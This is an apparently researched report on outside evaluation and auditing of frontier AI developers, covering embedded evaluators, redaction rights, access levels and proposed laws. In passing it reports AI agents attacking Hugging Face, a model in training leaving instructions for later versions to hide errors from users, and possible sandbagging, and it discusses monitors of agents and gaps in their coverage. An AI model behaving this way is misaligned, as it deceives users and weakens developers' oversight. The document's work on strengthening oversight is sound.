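Closer supervision gives developers more influence over tests that are supposed to be independent. An evaluator that has to explain why it needs internet access may reveal what it is testing, and a developer could refuse permission for a test it expects its model to fail.

Developers already have considerable power over evaluators. OpenAI approves its assessors' publications after reviewing them, and offers to pay the assessors, though some decline. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. This doesn't show that Anthropic was punishing AISI for publicising the July incident. But an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to accept the developer's conditions,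 even ones that weaken the test.

For a test that should have no internet access, the evaluator would need to tell the developer only how many connections the test machines made to outside addresses other than the model's own service. The correct number would always be zero. An accurate count would have exposed the fault at Irregular without revealing any test questions. The developer would have to trust the evaluator's count, but as far as anyone has shown, the problem in 2026 was an honest mistake.

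Tests that do need the internet are harder, because even a list of permitted websites may reveal which tools the evaluator expects the model to use. The evaluator could run the monitor itself, keep the full transcripts and network logs for an agreed period, and give the developer only the runs in which something went wrong. This would be compatible with zero data retention, since the evaluator would store what the developer deleted. But it would require the evaluator to report its own mistakes promptly and completely, and Irregular's findings did not even include a count of the incidents.

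## Evaluators working inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same day to give evaluators "employee-like access". An *embedded evaluator* has access to a company's internal systems, records or staff, and can see much more than one who sends test questions from outside.

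In July, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Altman made his promise after details of that attack had alarmed the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Amodei was responding to growing concern about runaway AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

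A company can monitor an embedded evaluator in ways it can't monitor one who tests a model on their own machines. The embedded evaluator works on a company laptop in the company's building, so the company can log every file they open. The company still can't know what the evaluator remembers or whom they talk to afterwards, which is why the two sides argued so much about publication and work for rival companies.

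### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had already let outside researchers in briefly to investigate after the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Reuters reported that they were due to have two days but got six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set only on the last visit. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

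The three evaluators worked for only six days, so they left much of the reading to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

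OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report. A contractual right to publish doesn't remove that pressure, because the company still decides whom to invite next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

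METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes stricter terms. Each organisation sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used an OpenAI device that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose redactions. A reader of such a summary can't tell whether the company removed a product name or the main piece of evidence.

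### What the companies wanted in return

A *redaction right* is the host's contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

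Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

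The companies' main worry was that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees observe the evaluators at work. This might stop an evaluator from copying a file, but the observer would also learn what the evaluator was looking for. Employees would probably be less willing to admit a mistake in front of a colleague who might report it. METR asked for private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A company could allow those interviews and still log which files an evaluator opened.

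Another proposal would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if the companies adopted this rule, it presumably applies to individuals, not whole organisations. It would still be a considerable burden for a small non-profit. An organisation that sent six people to each of four companies would need 24 people, and none of them could compare two companies' practices at first hand. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests of July 2026 showed how useful such comparisons can be.

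### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", including conversations with staff and a view of models during training, but says many details were still undecided. Anthropic also pointed out that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

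Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

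Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't choose its regulator.

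Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has it.

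### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It also published assessment protocols that it had developed with input from the assessors. Each engagement starts with an agreed scope, and the assessor receives the access needed for it.

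Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo needs the training records to assess the first claim, because questioning a finished model isn't enough. It could search the records for cases where a model hid a mistake and still earned a reward. OpenAI had reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors from users. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get records of the rewards and the model's reasoning where available, and will be able to question *checkpoints*, copies of a model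 saved during training.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the company trained a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR will choose its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, and will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

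Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will check whether OpenAI's own tests are good enough to detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

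| Evaluator | Access | Duration | Talking to staff | Funding | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's; details open in September | Investment planned over five years | Promised | Anthropic pays | Anthropic reserves approval of new evaluators' reports |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors; no customer data, privileged information or architecture | From October 2026 | Allowed, outside the excluded subjects | METR takes no payment | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
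| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, checkpoints, code and training records | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI authorises | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records of one training run | Unclear | Unclear | METR takes no payment | OpenAI says it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions |
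| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI can request redactions; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

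Transluce published unusually clear terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

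If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full report without redactions, so someone other than OpenAI's management can judge whether a redaction hid something important. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, so the public still has to trust OpenAI's governance.

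The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than the redactions. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive answers from a released model but only 40% from a newer one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce could publish the first result, but it couldn't publish the second until OpenAI released the newer model, even though that model might be the more dangerous one.

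### What employees can tell an evaluator

Staff often know about problems that nobody has written down. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR.

Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI provides an *attestation*, meaning the company's formal confirmation that the information is true. The signed statements that secure enclaves produce are also called attestations, but they are unrelated.

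Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for three weeks in August. If Apollo can see the gap in the system's logs, it can publish the finding. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the gap. OpenAI might confirm it, or show that the system was off for only three hours. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can say that it asked for an attestation and did not get one, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

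The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may misremember or repeat a rumour. Apollo's right to report a refusal also makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss an awkward fact unnoticed. But asking for an attestation can expose the source. If OpenAI authorised ten people to talk to Apollo and only two worked on that monitoring system, it could easily guess who had mentioned the gap. The engineer may have foreseen this before the interview and kept quiet.

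OpenAI staff had reason to be careful because the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety. Thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

All three criticised the terms that OpenAI announced in November, saying they were a retreat from Altman's promise and made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

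Their criticism of the new terms does not show that the accusation against them is false. A company can fairly dismiss someone for giving trade secrets to an outsider without permission, but dismissing someone for giving an evaluator information relevant to safety would be much harder to defend. It is hard to say which the three did without knowing exactly what they shared. Either way, their colleagues are likely to say less to the next evaluator. Anthropic's approach reduces this problem because its staff may tell METR anything outside a few listed subjects, so they don't have to guess what is allowed.

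### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November is the best evidence so far of what the public can learn from this kind of access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the project began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic's right to redact was also broader than under the October terms, because it could remove any non-public information. The report is therefore only a rough test of those terms.

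METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which means a year of work would produce what used to take between about 16 months and three years.

The estimate relied partly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many tests. Since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR warned that such tests may exaggerate the real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check.

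METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, though very uncertainly, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress had exactly doubled and AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic without AI's help would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, they said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. For instance, if AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project as a whole is only about 1.8 times faster:

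$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8$$

METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and was not very confident in the conclusion. Humans were still directing the research, but METR found signs that fully autonomous work by AI would soon become more important.

Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because METR had access to newer, unreleased models and included them. Under the rule that applies to Transluce at OpenAI, METR could not have published those models' results.

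### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The analysis of possible bottlenecks was also missing, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion that nothing obvious will slow Anthropic down, but can't check the reasoning behind it.

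METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It did so at the start of the report, in a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. METR also provided a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told METR to remove. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

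In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Because METR can state whether important material was removed, readers can tell a report with minor cuts from one that has lost most of its evidence. The summary of the OpenAI monitoring pilot did not help readers make that distinction.

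McCandlish said, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. His reasons were that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He considered the redactions the right trade-off but said Anthropic was still weighing it.

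The second reason is plausible. If Anthropic had found a particular way of using AI to improve training, rivals would want to copy it. But both reasons would justify removing much of the same material, so an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, which gave it another reason to protect its commercial secrets.

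Anthropic did not suppress METR's main conclusion, but that conclusion might appeal to investors as much as it worried regulators. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is a better sign of its independence, because Anthropic had little to gain from allowing it. METR had read both the public and the private versions, and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

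The finding may also matter for Anthropic's own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers did not entirely agree among themselves about the evidence. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the full report and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions. The public would then no longer depend on one organisation's judgement, and rivals would not get a roadmap.

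### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Free access gives METR less reason to please a company than a fee would, but METR needs the access to do its work, and a company could withdraw it.

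Accenture's position is more awkward. Anthropic is paying for its work directly, although Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. The partnership isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Having several clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but harsh findings about one might put off the others.

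On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". It later had more than 200 signatories. They argued that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that evaluators should refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation.

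The letter does not object to a fixed fee for an evaluation, so Accenture could accept Anthropic's money and still meet the payment condition, as long as a critical report cost it nothing. Accenture's other business might be a bigger problem, because the company helps businesses and governments adopt AI. If much of that work involved Anthropic's models, Accenture would have a commercial interest in the models' reputation.

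A fixed fee also doesn't remove the incentive to please a client who may not renew the contract. Huawei's evaluators in Britain published harsh findings even though Huawei owned and funded them. But they worked under government oversight, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. For example, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, according to thezvi, which suggests that it values its independence.

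### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access to OpenAI "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is stronger evidence of the limits on its access than outside critics' complaints, because Transluce negotiated the terms and wants to keep working with OpenAI.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack messages show what staff say to one another when they are not answering an outsider. At Anthropic, METR learned from Slack polls how much faster employees thought they had become.

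Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but its main criticisms rest on terms that the companies and assessors published. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, but still considers the assessments valuable and the assessors well chosen.

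OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson said assessors could ask to talk to employees not on the approved list, and could seek formal statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those most important for judging safety claims. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which are separate from Altman's promise.

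The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because OpenAI could have copied the terms Anthropic published a month earlier, which came much closer to giving assessors an employee's access. OpenAI may also have been worried about legal risk. California sued it that same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An assessor with free access to staff and messages might find more such incidents, and the state could try to use the findings in court.

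Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI was due to start in early December. Transluce has promised a list of the requests OpenAI refuses, which should give outsiders a way to judge whether OpenAI is widening access as it says it will. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results influence release decisions. They had not settled the details by mid-November.

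## Rules proposed for outside access to AI models

As OpenAI said, embedded evaluations had no agreed standards, but researchers had published two proposals in January 2026, one for testing models and one for auditing whole companies. Legislators have also been writing rules, and the American rules mostly let the developer choose its own evaluator.

### Access levels for the European Code of Practice

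The European Union's Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Developers that sign it promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. The Code doesn't define what each includes, so Charnock and colleagues propose three matching access levels (AL), each adding to the one before.

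| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Question the model and read its reasoning; use versions from earlier in training or without refusal training; switch filters off | Retrain the model on the evaluator's own data; see the probability of each possible next word; see the filters' responses | Read and alter the model's internal calculations; set a new training goal; test the filters separately |
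| Information | Subjects in the training data; standing instructions; how well the safeguards perform; the company's statements about its own tests | Tool settings; detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
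| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, had less than a week with the model. Even AL1, the lowest level, would have given them about four times as long.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is much better at biology than its predecessor. An evaluator wants to know whether the new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and has 200 multiple-choice questions about fixing failed laboratory work. The developer will release the model with filters whatever the result, but will monitor users more closely if the score is above 50%.

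With AL1 access, the evaluator switches off the filters, uses a version that doesn't refuse, and gets a score of 30%. The model's reasoning suggests that it was trying to answer correctly. But the developer may have trained it to avoid the subject, and a user who can retrain it might undo that training. With AL2 access, the evaluator retrains a copy on a few hundred other examples and repeats the test. If the score rises to 60%, the model probably had most of the knowledge already and the AL1 test missed it.

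This test therefore belongs at AL2. AL1 would be enough for a minor update to a model that had already passed. AL3 would be better if the developer intended to cancel the release after a high score, or if the evaluator suspected the model of deliberately giving wrong answers, which its internal calculations might reveal.

AL2 also makes the measurement more precise. If the model has a 30% chance of getting each question right and answers each one once, its score will typically vary by about 3.2 percentage points from run to run. The evaluator would have to average about 40 runs to reduce this to half a point. If the model answers without reasoning first, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the chance of a right answer directly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period.

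To prevent theft, Charnock and colleagues would keep the weights on the developer's servers and let evaluators send commands through an interface. They would also screen the evaluators, provide secure rooms for reading documents, and divide the work so that each person sees only what their role requires. Tampering seems easier to prevent, because the developer can give the evaluator a separate copy of the model to retrain, then delete that copy. These measures protect the weights better than they protect knowledge, since an evaluator who finds a weakness in a filter will remember it after leaving. Even so, they consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers.

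### Auditing the whole company

A thorough test of one model won't reveal whether staff are using a more dangerous one internally. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that also cover computing hardware and how a company makes safety decisions. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would look at misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

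The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, takes less of what the company says on trust, and covers risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
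- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take still less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

Suppose a company claims to monitor all internal use of its strongest model. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the monitor and accept the company's word that the monitor is always on. An auditor at AAL-2 might compare the monitor's logs with records of computer use. If the model ran for 1,000 hours and the logs cover 940, the company has to explain the other 60. At AAL-4, the auditor would also need proof that the company had not falsified the records of computer use.

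Depending on the audit, auditors would see the models' internal workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, and records of how the company is governed. They would also interview staff. The most sensitive material might be open only to some of the team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise anything too sensitive to share directly, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary. This is a weakness, because the AI agents that helped METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack often gave wrong answers.

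Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public might get a redacted one. A finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

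They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, and urge research into alternatives to having the audited company pay. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing, although their proposals would also put stricter rules on their own organisations.

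### What the European Union can demand

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to check whether the developer is obeying the law. It can also do so to investigate *systemic risks*, which are dangers from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The power covers developers whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice.

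The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It has to set a deadline and state its reasons, so the developer learns the purpose of the evaluation. But the developer doesn't choose or hire the experts, who must be independent of AI companies. The Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

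### California and Illinois

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to admit an auditor. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), rules out any duty to hire one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

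A developer that wants an audit chooses the organisation and can pay it at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't specify what the auditor may see, so the developer and auditor have to agree on this in their contract. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers have useful expertise, but they will help write criteria for the people who inspect their employers.

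Earlier drafts of SB 813 were stronger in some respects. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a version in which a new commission would have written a minimum standard and an advanced one. The first version gave developers a large reward for certification, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This is better for victims, because a certificate might be out of date by the time of the injury, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

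The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out covered audits, which SB 813 defines as those needed to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators also weakened this bill. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version, according to its official summary, stops them from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable report and immediately apply for a job at the company, unless another of the law's independence rules prevented it.

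Illinois goes further than California, with audits due to begin in 2028. A broader federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, could override several state laws that impose duties on developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). SB 813 may be less likely to be overridden because it imposes no such duties.

### Voluntary federal schemes

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for national security risks. Developers can choose whether to take part, and the examination can last up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported. The period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month has about 21 business days, so the order's maximum is close to the minimum length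 of an examination at AL1.

The government kept the detailed framework confidential. In September a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy group, urged Trump to release it. The government has good reason to hide its test questions. But it could publish how long it keeps a model, who may use it and what happens after a bad result, because those details would not help anyone pass the tests.

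On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so an auditor has no legal right to enter a company that changes its mind.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make outside access compulsory. It has separate rules for two groups of companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

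A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was following its own published safety rules. "Large" means having had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. The auditor would have access to all the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

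A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge both whether the company followed the safety rules and whether the rules were good enough, and would cover models the company used only internally.

The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, as Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain did. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was enough. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model.

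Under HB9925, a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing a verifier access. The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| Rule | Must the developer admit the evaluator? | Who chooses? | Who pays? | What may the developer see or withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, on request | The Commission | The Act does not charge the developer | Sees the reasons for the request; has no general right to withhold trade secrets |
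| SB 813 | No | The developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows |
| June executive order | No | The federal government | Not public | Not public |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal rule | No legal rule | No legal rule |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Yes | The developer | The developer | Can restrict notes and copies; can redact the public report |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Yes | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | Receives reports at the same time as the government; can redact the public report |

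### Where the safeguards conflict

Developers want to vet evaluators, make them work in secure rooms, bind them to confidentiality and hold them liable for leaks. Evaluators want to be protected from retaliation, control their findings and keep their tests secret. Several of these demands are hard to meet at the same time.

**Secure rooms and evidence.** Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could stop its annual auditor from taking notes or keeping copies. Suppose the auditor reads a log in a secure room and reports that a monitor was off for three days. If the developer later disputes this, the auditor may have no evidence. The rules for licensed verifiers are better, because both sides would have to keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years. A sealed archive that neither side could alter would let the annual auditor prove its finding without taking documents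 away.

**Confidentiality and control of findings.** Both types of report under the bill could omit trade secrets and security information, but the public version would have to describe and justify the omissions. With a licensed verifier's report, officials could also read the full text and ask the Commerce Department to rule within 30 days on a redaction they considered excessive. METR had no outside body to rule on redactions when Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the November report.

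For the annual audit, one clause gives the Department a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Department an unredacted copy of anything the developer has redacted. Congress would need to clarify which applies, because the Department can't judge a redaction without seeing the redacted text.

**Deep access and secret tests.** In the biology example, the evaluator needed AL2 access to retrain the model, so it had to send its training examples to the developer's servers. The more deeply an evaluator examines a model, the more the developer can learn about the test. Secure enclaves aren't yet practical for most of this deeper work. Lawmakers would have to add a right to keep the test secret, because a right of access doesn't include one. For instance, they could require zero data retention for such tests, though this would be hard to enforce.

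**Vetting and retaliation.** A developer that can reject individual evaluators for security reasons can also reject its critics. Britain avoided this problem at Huawei's centre by having the government vet the staff. A developer can exclude critics just as effectively by replacing them after a harsh report, and the FRONTIER Act's section on verifiers doesn't limit how often it may replace a verifier. AB 1405 protects whistleblowers at an auditing firm from retaliation by the firm, but not from a developer that stops hiring the firm.

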